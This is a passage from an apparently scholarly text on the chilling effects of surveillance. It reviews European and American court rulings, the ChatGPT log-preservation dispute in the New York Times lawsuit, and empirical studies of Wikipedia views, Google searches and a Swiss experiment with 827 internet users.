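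The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) turned this approach into a more exact test. Zakharov, who edited an aviation magazine and chaired the local branch of a press freedom group, complained that mobile phone companies had installed equipment that let Russia's security service intercept any call. Russian courts dismissed his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his own calls. The judges in Strasbourg, who now wrote of a "threat" of surveillance where *Klass* had "menace", asked two things of him instead:

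- **Could the law affect him?** It could if he belonged to a group that it targeted, or if it allowed the authorities to intercept anyone's communications.
- **Did his country offer an effective remedy to people who suspected surveillance?** If it didn't, he need not show any risk that he had been a target. If it did, he would have to show that something about his personal situation put him at risk.

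The European Court of Human Rights allowed Zakharov to complain without further proof because Russian law covered every mobile phone user and offered no effective remedy. It went on to find that Russia had violated Article 8. The court held that where people have no way to check whether the state is abusing secret powers, widespread suspicion of abuse "cannot be said to be unjustified". The same suspicion might be groundless in a country with good remedies.

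In its census judgment of December 15, 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had explained more fully why such fears matter. The government planned to question the whole population, and the census law allowed local authorities to use the answers to correct their registers of residents. To challenge a law directly, complainants had to show that it affected them personally, presently and directly. They could show this before filling in a form because everyone had to answer the census.

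The judges reasoned that people who don't know whether someone is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention. For example, a person who expects the authorities to note her presence at a meeting may stay at home. This harms both her and a democracy that depends on citizens taking part. The judges therefore developed a right to "informational self-determination", under which people should in principle decide how others use their personal data. They allowed most of the census to go ahead but struck down the plan to use census data to correct the registers.

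In 2006 the European Union required telephone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, though not what they said. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the companies had to keep these records for six months to two years. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the requirement in the Irish High Court, saying that it owned a mobile phone and had used it since June 2006. The Irish judge took a "more relaxed approach" to the group's standing, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*. In Austria, more than 11,000 people joined a similar challenge.

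Irish and Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the Data Retention Directive, which required telecom companies to keep records of customers' communications, was valid. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down the whole directive. It held that storing the records interfered with privacy and that letting officials see them was a further interference, whether or not the records were sensitive or anyone had been "inconvenienced in any way". In paragraph 37, the court called the interference particularly serious and added that keeping and using records without telling people was likely to make them feel "that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance". This likely feeling helped to show how serious the interference was, but no complainant had to prove that she felt watched.

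The European decisions are weaker evidence about human behaviour than they may seem. The judges inferred how people would react, without requiring proof that anyone had made fewer calls or stayed away from a meeting. On freedom of expression, the Court of Justice of the European Union said only that an effect was "not inconceivable".

### Why the two lines diverge

American judges may be no less worried about surveillance, but the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as a limit on judges' power over the rest of government. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), Chief Justice Burger feared that if plaintiffs didn't have to show an injury, courts would become "virtually continuing monitors" of the executive, a job he thought belonged to Congress. He expressly took no view on whether the Army's surveillance system was a good idea.

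The European Court of Human Rights doesn't normally let people challenge a law in the abstract, but it makes an exception for secret surveillance because secrecy would otherwise put such laws beyond challenge. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* made much the same argument. Justice Alito answered that courts may not hear a case merely because nobody else could bring it, and that the law could be reviewed in other ways. For instance, a special court already reviewed the government's procedures, and the government had to notify people before using intercepted material against them at trial. The notice requirement does little for people whom the government never prosecutes, including many who have stopped making calls for fear of being monitored.

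Zakharov and the *Clapper* plaintiffs would probably have fared differently in each other's courts. Zakharov had no evidence that anyone had intercepted his calls, and the lack of such evidence defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. The *Clapper* plaintiffs would have had a good chance in Strasbourg. Those who regularly spoke to the families of terrorism suspects could have argued that their work put them at risk, even if the judges there had considered American remedies effective.

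The European approach is easier to defend when surveillance is secret, because a person can't reasonably be expected to prove what the state is hiding from her. A court that finds an interference can still rule for the state if the state justifies it, as Germany did in *Klass*. The American rule ends the case before the state has to justify anything. Of the theories of harm discussed earlier, the republican view fits the European cases best, because the judges objected to power that wasn't sufficiently checked, whether or not anyone had used it.

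### What carries over to companies

Most of these judgments limit what states may do. The First Amendment, on which the plaintiffs in *Laird* relied, does not stop a private company from discouraging speech. Article 8 binds governments, although it can require them to protect people from intrusion by others. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, private companies held the records, but the law required them to.

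The demand for a concrete harm does carry over, because it applies to anyone who sues in an American federal court. Suppose the user who kept her question about syphilis to herself sued the company behind the assistant. The company would cite *Clapper* and argue that she had chosen not to ask. Her best reply might come from *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), in which the Supreme Court let people sue a company after its pollution led them to stop using a river. In *Clapper*, Alito wrote for the Court that *Laidlaw* was different because nobody denied the pollution, so the only dispute was whether staying away was reasonable. When an assistant shows a user what it has saved about her, there is likewise no doubt that it is collecting information.

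She would still need to show that the company, like the polluter, was breaking the law. She could also compare the profile to an intrusion upon seclusion, but the company would answer that she had typed the information herself. That answer would be weaker if the assistant had inferred an illness she never mentioned. She might also be able to sue in state court, since the constitutional limit on federal courts does not bind state courts.

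In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies directly and lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In December 2023, in a case that followed a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's fear that others might misuse her data could itself be damage. She must prove that fear and show that the organization broke the regulation. The ruling comes closer than the American cases to compensating people for fear alone, but it concerns the fear of misuse, so a user who simply dislikes the feeling that an assistant is studying her has a less certain claim.

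### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The same disagreement arose over AI assistants in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence and worried that OpenAI was deleting them. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even to chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete, which the company usually erased within 30 days.

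Two users tried to intervene. Wang denied the first user's request because he had filed on behalf of his company, and a company needs a lawyer to represent it. The second, Aidan Hunt, said that he sometimes gave ChatGPT highly sensitive information and had learned of the order by chance from an online forum. He argued that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program". He added that limiting the order to the assistant's answers offered little protection, because the answers often repeat the question.

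In June 2025, Wang refused Hunt's request to join the case. She held that his privacy questions were a side issue in a copyright case. She also rejected the comparison with mass surveillance, reasoning that a private company was keeping data it already held, for the limited purpose of a lawsuit, and that courts are not law enforcement agencies. She ruled only on whether Hunt could join, so her decision doesn't settle whether a user's fear of being recorded is a harm.

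Wang was right that keeping evidence for a lawsuit differs from a program to watch the population, but Hunt still had reason to worry. A user who had deleted a chat about an illness believed it would soon be gone, but the order kept it in storage. She may not care much why it was kept, particularly if she knows that AI companies sometimes report users to the police on their own initiative. Under the reasoning in *Digital Rights Ireland*, compulsory storage like this would probably count as an interference that needs justification, even if nobody read the chats. The logs also contained what people had discussed, which the European phone records did not. A court might still have found the order justified because it was temporary and served a specific lawsuit.

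OpenAI objected to the order too, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections on June 26. The parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve new chats as of September 26, and Wang approved the agreement on October 9, 2025. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion practices, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and some future logs from accounts the publishers had identified.

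The dispute then moved from storing chats to handing them over. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search for the relevant ones instead. She refused on December 2. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026, finding that she had weighed users' privacy properly and did not have to choose the least intrusive option. He distinguished the users from people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

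That distinction is sound but incomplete, because people who confide in an assistant are not agreeing to let a newspaper's lawyers read what they wrote. Safeguards such as the lawyers' duty to keep the chats confidential reduce the danger, but a long conversation about someone's health or job can identify her even without her name.

Users may also misjudge which chats are at risk. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it did not include the chats that OpenAI had to save in the summer of 2025. A user who feared that the Times would receive a chat she deleted that summer was mistaken about this sample, and might have had more reason to worry about a forgotten chat from 2023. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. If the total was 20 billion, each conversation had a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, but someone with a thousand conversations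 from that period had about a 63% chance of having at least one included.

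## Searches and reading after the 2013 surveillance revelations

On June 6, 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published stories based on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The stories described how the NSA collected phone records and, through a program called PRISM, data from major technology companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but most people learned of it only that June.

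The leak therefore works as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can use to separate possible causes. Government surveillance and people's beliefs about it usually change together, but in June 2013 beliefs changed on a known date while the surveillance stayed much the same. If people then stopped reading lawful material, the likely cause was their new beliefs.

This experiment lacks an uninformed group for comparison because almost everyone heard the news. In a Pew survey the following year, 87% of American adults had heard at least something about the government's monitoring. Researchers therefore had to compare behaviour before and after the leak, and they could mistake the effects of anything else that changed that summer for effects of the leak.

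### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

American judges had refused to accept plaintiffs' fears as proof of harm, and the legal scholar Jonathon Penney wanted evidence that didn't rely on people's own accounts. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to Wikipedia articles that readers worried about surveillance might avoid. He took the keywords listed under terrorism among those the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and looked up the English article for each. A few terms, such as "plot", had no matching article. The other 48 articles ranged from "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" to "Nigeria" and "pirates", and drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

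To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, rate each one from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 1.95 for how likely they thought they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about the topic. The average was 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Penney takes the second figure as a sign that surveillance could deter readers, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3. Only seven topics scored above 3 for avoidance, all about weapons, explosives or attacks. Few people would be afraid to open many of the other articles among the 48, which should make any chilling effect harder to detect.

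Penney then used an interrupted time series, a method that compares the course of a measurement before and after an event. He added up the views of all the articles for each of the 32 months, split the series at June 2013 and fitted a straight line to each part. The equation is:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since May 2013

"After" is 0 through May 2013 and 1 from June, and the last term is 0 until June. The results below leave out the article on Hamas, for reasons explained shortly.

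- **a, the starting level,** was about 2.29 million views a month.
- **b, the monthly growth before the leak,** was 41,421 views.
- **c, the sudden change in June,** was a loss of 693,617 views.
- **d, the change in monthly growth,** was −67,513, so that a gain of 41,421 views a month became a loss of 26,092.

The method is better than comparing averages because it allows for growth or decline that was already under way. But it assumes that the earlier growth would have continued in a straight line, and nobody knows whether it would have. The line from before the leak reaches about 3.6 million views when extended to August 2014, while the line fitted to the later months ends at about 1.9 million.

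Penney excluded the Hamas article because of two wars in Gaza. It usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014. With the article included, the sudden drop is larger, but the change in trend is not statistically significant. Excluding it is reasonable, since a war near the end of the series pulls the trend line after the revelations upwards, but Penney's evidence for a lasting decline depends on that decision.

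### Where 20 and 30 percent come from

The news site Common Dreams (2016) reported that views had fallen by 20 percent. Citizen Lab, the institute where Penney was a fellow, put the fall at "nearly 30 percent" in its notice *Chilling Effects* (2016). Penney's article contains several figures that measure different things.

| Comparison | Articles | Fall in views |
|---|---|---|
| Average month before and after the leak | All 48 | 19.5% |
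| Sudden drop in June 2013 | All 48 | Over 30% |
| Sudden drop in June 2013 | 47, without Hamas | Just under 25% |
| Sudden drop in June 2013 | The 30 rated most sensitive, after exclusions | About 26% |
| Sudden drop in June 2013 | All of English Wikipedia | About 15% |

The 20 percent figure is the difference between two averages, and the higher figure reflects the sudden drop. Traffic to Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, so neither figure measures the chilling effect. Penney subtracts this general fall, which leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points for the 47 articles and 11 for the 30 most sensitive.

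He also compared the sensitive articles with three groups that readers had less reason to fear: articles about security agencies, articles about infrastructure such as bridges and airports, and popular articles such as "Breaking Bad". Views of the infrastructure articles fell by only 2% in June, and views of the popular ones showed no significant change.

The security articles fit Penney's argument less well. After he removed two with unusual spikes, views of the rest fell by about 19% in June. Penney calls this fall statistically insignificant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. The fall was no longer significant once he corrected for the tendency of one month's figures to resemble the last. He doesn't test whether the falls differ between groups. A rough calculation from his uncorrected standard errors suggests that chance could explain the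 gap between terrorism and security articles, but probably not the gap between terrorism and infrastructure articles.

### The government's reanalysis

Penney's study soon became evidence in court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had sued the NSA in March 2015 and later hired Penney as an expert. The Department of Justice hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to review Penney's work. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, reexamined the monthly figures for each article and argued that the decline had begun before the leak.

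Salzberg found that only two of the 48 articles had their busiest month in May 2013, while 35 peaked earlier and 11 peaked later. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an article could peak during a news event in 2012 and still lose readers suddenly in June 2013. Penney made this point in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), saying that his model did not require a peak in May. Salzberg also complained that half of the monthly totals lay outside the 95% confidence band around Penney's lines. Such bands usually show uncertainty about the position of the line, and if this one does, there is no reason to expect 95% of the monthly totals to fall inside it.

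His argument about the Boston Marathon bombing is much stronger. The attack took place in April 2013, two months before the leak. Views of "jihad" more than doubled around that time, to over 200,000 a month. "Ammonium nitrate", a chemical that some news reports linked to the bomb, had 138,363 views in April, compared with an average of 49,316 for March and May. Total views of the 47 articles peaked in April and were already falling in May. Some of the June drop may therefore have come from readers losing interest in the bombing.

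Penney replied that the articles people rated most sensitive showed the clearest drop in June. These were "improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate". But people are also most likely to look up such topics after a bombing, so the drop could reflect either fear of surveillance or fading interest in the attack. Penney has a better answer on the individual outliers, because his 2016 analysis of the most sensitive articles had already left out "ammonium nitrate" and the drop remained.

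The two experts also disagreed about using June as the breakpoint. Salzberg showed that the same model also produced a significant change when the break was placed a month or two earlier. This is expected when a series rises and then falls, since a break almost anywhere near the top will fit fairly well. Penney responded by comparing models with breaks in March, April, May and June. He repeatedly left out one month, refitted each model and measured its errors. The June model did best in 46 of 48 tests.

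That score exaggerates the evidence. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) points out that Penney tested total views and average views separately, although the average is just the total divided by the number of articles. The sets of articles also overlapped heavily. More importantly, every model in the comparison had a single break and no term for the bombing. June may be the best single break, but the tests don't show that the leak explains the drop better than the bombing followed by a summer lull would.

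English Wikipedia tends to lose readers in summer, when schools are closed, as a Wikimedia representative confirmed under questioning. Six of the 15 months after the leak were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before it, so the season could have lowered average views after the leak. Penney saw no reason to expect large seasonal swings in reading about terrorism. Salzberg found a significant summer dip in views of the 48 articles, but with fewer than three years of data he could not fully separate the effect of the season from that of the news.

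### Did the decline last?

People may have read just as much about terrorism over the following year but in newer articles, which could explain the decline without any fear of surveillance. The government's keyword list dated from 2011, so it included several branches of al-Qaeda but not the Islamic State or Syria. By Salzberg's count, the article on the Islamic State drew more than 600,000 views a month from mid-2015, more than any of the 48 articles. Fading interest in the older topics would explain a slow decline better than a sudden one.

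The shift to phones is another possible cause of the decline. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised Penney's care with statistics but noted that his counts covered only desktop computers. Salzberg calculated that the mobile share of English Wikipedia's traffic rose from 12% to 32% during the study. If total readership had stayed constant, this shift alone would have reduced desktop views by 23%.

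Penney argued that the articles he studied were not simply following Wikipedia's general trend, since overall traffic kept growing after June 2013. But his overall figures included phones, while his article views covered only desktop traffic, so the comparison was unfair. The security and infrastructure articles are a better check because Penney drew their views from the same desktop source. Neither group showed a significant change in trend, which suggests that the move to phones does not fully explain the decline in the articles he studied.

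The strongest evidence against a permanent effect comes from later data. Salzberg added figures from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no lasting fall. Penney objected that only the new figures included mobile views. Salzberg then adjusted the old figures using the mobile share for Wikipedia as a whole, and views in 2015 and 2016 were still at or above their level in 2012 to 2014. The downward trend Penney found clearly did not continue, but there could still be a small lasting effect that these figures don't show, because the adjustment is crude and terrorist attacks in Europe brought in many readers during those years.

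An appeals court dismissed the lawsuit because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, so the case didn't settle the argument. The Supreme Court declined to review the dismissal on February 21, 2023 (RNA News, 2023).

### A smaller fall on Google

Penney took his basic design from Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's study of Google searches, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, whose 2017 version covers 41 countries. They too used the Department of Homeland Security's keywords, and they asked independent raters how sensitive each search term was. Penney modeled his own raters' questions on theirs, including whether looking up a topic might get someone into trouble with the government. Marthews and Tucker also tracked popular searches as a rough control. If fear of surveillance was changing what people searched for, sensitive searches should have fallen compared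 with harmless ones.

In the 2015 version, they found that searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the leak. Penney points out that their source, Google Trends, doesn't publish the number of searches, only a term's popularity relative to all searches on a scale from 0 to 100. A term's score can therefore fall just because other searches grew. Penney also notes that the data in that version ended in mid-December 2013, too soon to show a lasting change.

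The result may also depend on which other variables the model includes. Salzberg noted that one analysis in the 2017 version added variables and appeared to find a smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant. He was working for the government and mentioned this only briefly, and one analysis doesn't cancel the others. Still, it is a reason to think the 5% estimate could shrink.

The best-supported of these results is a modest, temporary fall in sensitive searches. Google's figures allow a comparison between terms of different sensitivity in many countries, whereas Penney's largest numbers depend on a trend line fitted to 17 months of data that end just after a bombing. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), which examined searches on Microsoft's Bing, also found that people changed their behaviour at first but that the changes "faded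 quickly". Wikipedia's drop in June is compatible with such a brief reaction, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence for a permanent decline is the weakest.

Even if the 5% figure were reliable, it would not show how many people were affected. One searcher in twenty might have stopped searching for sensitive topics entirely, or everyone might have searched for them slightly less often. The first would be much more serious for the people concerned. Distinguishing between the two requires data on individuals, which a later randomized experiment collected.

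### Some people changed search engines

People who avoid a Google search because of surveillance may still find the answer elsewhere. In *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose after the leak. Someone who took a question there because of surveillance had changed her behaviour, but she could still find what she wanted. She lost little more than convenience, like the user who phones a clinic instead of asking an assistant.

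The rise in DuckDuckGo's traffic doesn't show that the people who left Google were those with sensitive questions. Some may have moved all their searches on principle, and others may have tried DuckDuckGo once out of curiosity. A change of search engine also wouldn't explain a fall in Wikipedia views, because a reader who reached an article through DuckDuckGo would still be counted. Her view would be missing from Penney's figures only if she read about the subject elsewhere or not at all, and he acknowledges that he can't tell from his data which of these happened.

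### From silence to conformity

Page views can show that people read less, but not why. In 2016 Penney considered two explanations. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer described chilling effects mainly as a fear of prosecution combined with uncertainty about the law. Daniel Solove emphasized a wider range of dangers, including leaks and being labelled a deviant. He compared surveillance to pollution and said it encourages everyone to conform. Penney preferred Solove's explanation because he saw no evidence that the authorities were prosecuting people for reading Wikipedia.

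In his 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney makes conformity the central outcome. He argues that people who feel watched not only keep quiet but also adjust what they say and do to what they think others expect. A student might still write an essay about terrorism but choose a safer argument, or a user might still ask an assistant about syphilis but pretend the question is for a class.

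This captures losses that his Wikipedia study could not have detected, since the student may open the same articles as before. It also makes the theory harder to test. If both silence and continued speech can be signs of a chilling effect, a researcher needs to know what the person would have said unobserved. People also conform for reasons unrelated to surveillance, such as politeness or a wish for good marks. A rise in page views, by contrast, would have counted as evidence against a chilling effect.

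## A six-week experiment with 827 internet users

In September and October 2023, Festic and colleagues ran a six-week experiment with internet users in Switzerland. Unlike counts of page views and searches, the experiment could follow individuals. The researchers sent participants short news articles and randomly chose whether each one mentioned surveillance. This randomization also removes the main difficulty with Penney's Wikipedia study, because a bombing or a school holiday would affect readers equally, whichever version of an article they received.

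### One topic, two articles

The participants came from a panel run by the polling company YouGov and matched the German-speaking Swiss online population aged 16 and over in gender, age and education. The original sample had 1,026 people, and the researchers analysed the 827 who answered at least 12 of the 19 prompts. The participants thought the study was about how people read news online.

At each prompt, a participant saw a notification and then read an article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Every topic had a neutral version and a surveillance version. For abortion, the neutral article covered a new ban in some US states. The surveillance article described women deleting their period-tracking apps because they feared someone could use the data in connection with the ban. The notification mentioned data collection only in the surveillance version.

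At every prompt, each participant had a 70% chance of getting the surveillance version, regardless of what they had received before. Someone who answered all 19 prompts could therefore expect about 13 surveillance articles and six neutral ones. The researchers wanted most people to have read many surveillance articles by the end.

After the article, participants answered questions about three kinds of behaviour. For searching, they said whether they felt comfortable looking up sensitive information on the topic in their own browser, and those who did had to paste in a result and its link. For sharing opinions, they rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel giving their view of the topic on an online service they liked. For revealing personal information, they got a direct question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination, and could answer yes, no, or that they didn't feel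 comfortable answering online. The researchers left out this last question where they thought it would be unethical or too intrusive.

### What changed

The surveillance version lowered comfort with sharing an opinion by 0.17 points on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). It also lowered the odds of being comfortable searching by 13% and the odds of answering the personal question by 23%. All three results are unlikely to be due to chance.

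In the same data, women's comfort with sharing opinions was 0.36 points lower than men's, and people with a university education scored 0.18 points higher than people without one. A single article therefore shifted comfort by about as much as the difference between the two education groups, at least for the few minutes before participants answered.

The drop in opinion sharing was small but widespread. Festic and colleagues estimate that individual effects ranged from a fall of about 0.50 to a rise of 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, roughly five in six participants became less comfortable sharing opinions and one in six became more so. The researchers call such a rise a "warming effect" and suggest that some people assert a freedom when they feel someone is threatening it. The published results don't include a similar range for searching, the behaviour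 that the Google and Wikipedia figures concern.

The researchers also looked for groups that react more strongly, and found no sign that age, gender or education made a difference. This result is fairly informative for opinions, but for searching and revealing personal information, the statistical models that would have tested for these differences in individual reactions failed to produce a solution.

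### The same person at different times

All three results are within-person effects, which compare each participant with herself. In an invented example, a cautious participant rates her comfort at 2.0 after neutral articles and 1.8 after surveillance articles, while a bolder one gives 4.5 and 4.3. Both ratings drop by 0.2. Comparing only the bold participant's surveillance score (4.3) with the cautious participant's neutral score (2.0) would wrongly suggest that surveillance articles make people more comfortable. Comparing each person with herself removes such lasting differences in temperament, which in this study were much larger than the effect of any article.

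A between-person effect would mean that people who read more surveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable on average than people who read fewer. Festic and colleagues found little evidence of one. The association was not statistically significant for sharing opinions or revealing personal information. It was significant for searching (p = 0.031), but would not be after the usual correction for running three tests.

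These weak results are largely due to the design. The experiment had no group that read only neutral articles, so participants' total exposure differed only by chance, and only slightly. Among people who answered every prompt, nearly four in five would have received between 11 and 15 surveillance articles. Such small differences make it hard to learn what effect total exposure had.

The resulting estimates are very imprecise. For opinions, the best estimate is that someone who read only surveillance articles would score 0.42 points lower than someone who read none, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.9 points lower to about 0.1 points higher. That range easily includes 0.17 points lower, the expected difference if each article had only an immediate effect. The between-person results are therefore consistent with the within-person results, but they leave open whether the effects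 of repeated reminders accumulate.

That question matters because Büchi and colleagues hypothesized that each scare leaves a small permanent loss. In *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2024) examined how answers changed over the experiment's 19 prompts. The average feeling of being watched rose from 3.53 to 3.80 on a five-point scale. People became less willing to reveal personal information, as the hypothesis predicts, but more comfortable sharing opinions. In the later analysis by Festic and colleagues, comfort sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the whole study, more than the surveillance version lowered it at any one prompt.

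Odermatt and colleagues interpret the fall as accumulating chilling effects, and suggest that the rise may partly reflect recovery between prompts. Because their theory can explain a trend in either direction, the two trends do little to support it. The trends could also have come from participants getting used to the study, or from the topics, which changed from one prompt to the next. Measuring how much of either trend came from reading about surveillance would have required a group that read neutral articles throughout.

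If unease carried over from one prompt to the next, the within-person figures are too small. Most neutral articles came after a surveillance article, so lingering discomfort would have lowered the neutral scores too, narrowing the gap between neutral and surveillance scores.

### From odds ratios to unasked questions

An odds ratio of 0.87 means that the odds of being comfortable searching were 13% lower, not that 13% fewer people were comfortable. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50% of people would be comfortable after a neutral article, the odds are 1. Multiplying by 0.87 gives odds of 0.87, which is 46.5% of people (0.87 divided by 1.87). If 80% would be comfortable, the odds are 4, which become 3.48, or 77.7%. The same odds ratio produces a smaller drop when nearly everyone is comfortable to begin with.

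The table applies this to a million occasions on which someone considers a sensitive question.

| Comfortable after a neutral article | Searching, after a surveillance article | Fewer per million | Revealing personal information, after a surveillance article | Fewer per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 35,000 | 43.5% | 65,000 |
| 80% | 77.7% | 23,000 | 75.5% | 45,000 |
| 95% | 94.3% | 7,000 | 93.6% | 14,000 |

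The upper rows are probably more realistic for searching. Odermatt and colleagues report average scores of 1.56 at the first prompt and 1.63 at the last. If they coded discomfort as 1 and comfort as 2, around 60% of participants were comfortable.

The figures are rough. The confidence interval for searching is wide, so at a baseline of 50% the loss could be from about 12,000 to 60,000 per million. The table also uses the same baseline for everyone, but some people are comfortable with almost any topic and others with almost none, and an article can hardly change how comfortable either group is. If we allow for the differences between people that Festic and colleagues estimate, a standard approximation reduces the loss at an average baseline of 50% from 35,000 to about 25,000 per million.

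Even 25,000 would overstate the number of questions that go unasked, because people can feel uneasy about a search and do it anyway, as many do when they give medical information to chatbots despite worrying about its privacy. As a hypothetical, if one in five of those who lost their comfort also dropped the question, 5,000 questions per million would disappear. Some of those people would then ask a doctor or a friend. The experiment did not measure how many people drop a question or how many of them ask someone else.

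The three outcomes differ in how close they come to real abstaining. Sharing an opinion was hypothetical, because nobody had to post anything. Declining the vaccination question was a real refusal, though participants withheld only an answer to a university's survey and lost nothing by it. Searching lies in between. Participants who counted as comfortable had actually looked something up, because they had produced a link. But they also had to show the researchers what they had found, and someone willing to search for a symptom might not want to share the result.

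The experiment also measured the effect of one more reminder on people who already knew that companies and governments collect their data. Festic and colleagues point out that everyday life had given all the participants, including those who read a neutral article, a kind of baseline treatment. Surveillance could make people hold back much more overall than one article does, but this design can't measure the total.

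### Was it the feeling of being watched?

At every prompt, participants also rated four statements adapted from the perceived surveillance scale, such as "My every move is watched online". These ratings were a manipulation check, a test of whether the surveillance articles made participants feel more watched. They barely differed, averaging 3.77 after surveillance articles and 3.69 after neutral ones. Once the researchers accounted for differences between people and for the passage of time, the estimated effect was 0.04 points.

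Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 points, about four times as much as the feeling of being watched rose, with both measured on scales from 1 to 5. If the articles lowered comfort only by making people feel watched, a one-point increase in that feeling would have to lower comfort by more than four points, but the largest possible drop is four. Even the raw difference of 0.08 in feeling watched would imply a drop of two points for each one-point increase. It is much more likely that something else in the articles also lowered comfort.

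One possible explanation that still fits the theory is that an article can make the consequences of surveillance seem worse without making the reader feel more watched. A woman who reads about period-tracking apps may have always believed that companies watch her, but may never have thought about what a prosecutor could do with the data. If she holds back because the consequences now seem worse, that is still a chilling effect.

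Other possible explanations have little to do with surveillance. A reader who has just learned about an abortion ban may have an opinion ready, while one who has read about apps may feel she doesn't know enough to comment. The surveillance articles may also have been more alarming in general, and alarmed people may prefer to keep quiet. A third version of each article could have helped separate these explanations. For abortion, it might have described women facing prosecution after a neighbour reported them, which is just as frightening but involves no digital traces.

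The four statements may, however, be a poor measure of a passing reaction, because they describe a general belief and about 82% of the variation in the answers came from stable differences between people. The average also started fairly high, which left limited room for it to rise. So the experiment gives good evidence that reading such articles makes people less comfortable, and weaker evidence that this happens because they feel more watched.

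Festic and colleagues dropped two of the 19 topics, the online grooming of children and household electricity use, because the surveillance version had not raised the feeling of being watched. Choosing topics after seeing some of the results can make a study's findings look stronger than they are, but the risk is limited here because the choice depended on this manipulation check, not on the outcomes, and versions were still randomly assigned within each of the remaining 17 topics. However, the check was too noisy to single out topics reliably. With some 770 answers per topic and an average difference of 0.08, a rough calculation suggests that about two topics in 19 would fail the check by chance even if the articles worked equally well for all of them. The two dropped topics may have been no different from the rest, so the safest estimate would include them.

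The results also rely heavily on what participants reported about themselves. To see whether the results matched everyday life, the researchers invited 33 participants to group discussions in April and May 2024. None had guessed what the study was about, which makes it less likely that people had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Most recognized themselves in their own results. Some thought they had held back less in the study than in daily life, because they trusted the university and had agreed to take part. Festic and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimated chilling effects.

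That is plausible, since a university is less threatening than an advertiser or a government. But by then the participants had seen their personal results and heard the researchers present the study, so they knew what the researchers were looking for. Their remarks about everyday life also rely on self-diagnosis, which an experiment is supposed to replace.

### Advertising that follows people from screen to screen

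In *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication*, Joanna Strycharz and Claire Segijn (2024) studied a narrower kind of surveillance, in which companies use what someone watches on television to choose the advertisements on their phone. In an April 2021 survey, they described this practice to 148 Americans and 156 Dutch people, then asked how likely respondents were to change their habits now that they knew the timing of such advertisements was deliberate. The Americans were more inclined to change how they used media, while the Dutch were more inclined to watch more television and use several devices at once.

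Strycharz and Segijn suggest that Europe's stricter privacy law may reassure Dutch users, or may give them a sense of control that makes them careless. The difference may also have a simpler explanation, since the Americans were 34 years old on average and the Dutch 47, and the two groups came from different survey panels. More importantly, everyone read the same description, so the survey can't show what people would have said without it.

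Their definition of a chilling effect is also broader than the one used by Festic and colleagues. It includes watching more television, which is not a form of holding back, and changing phone settings, which may be a sensible precaution that does the user no harm.

Strycharz and Segijn also ran an online experiment with 536 people in the same two countries (*Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising*, 2024). They compared ways of collecting data, including online profiling and watermarking, in which a phone's microphone picks up an inaudible signal in a broadcast. Chilling effects came mostly from watermarking and were more common in the United States. Watermarking may have had a stronger effect because a phone listening in the living room seems more intrusive than a record of visited websites. If the method of collection matters this much, a result about one kind of surveillance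 may not apply to another. The 19 articles in the Swiss experiment covered a wide range of topics, so its average depends less on any one practice but is harder to apply to a particular product.

### Does a strong need protect people?

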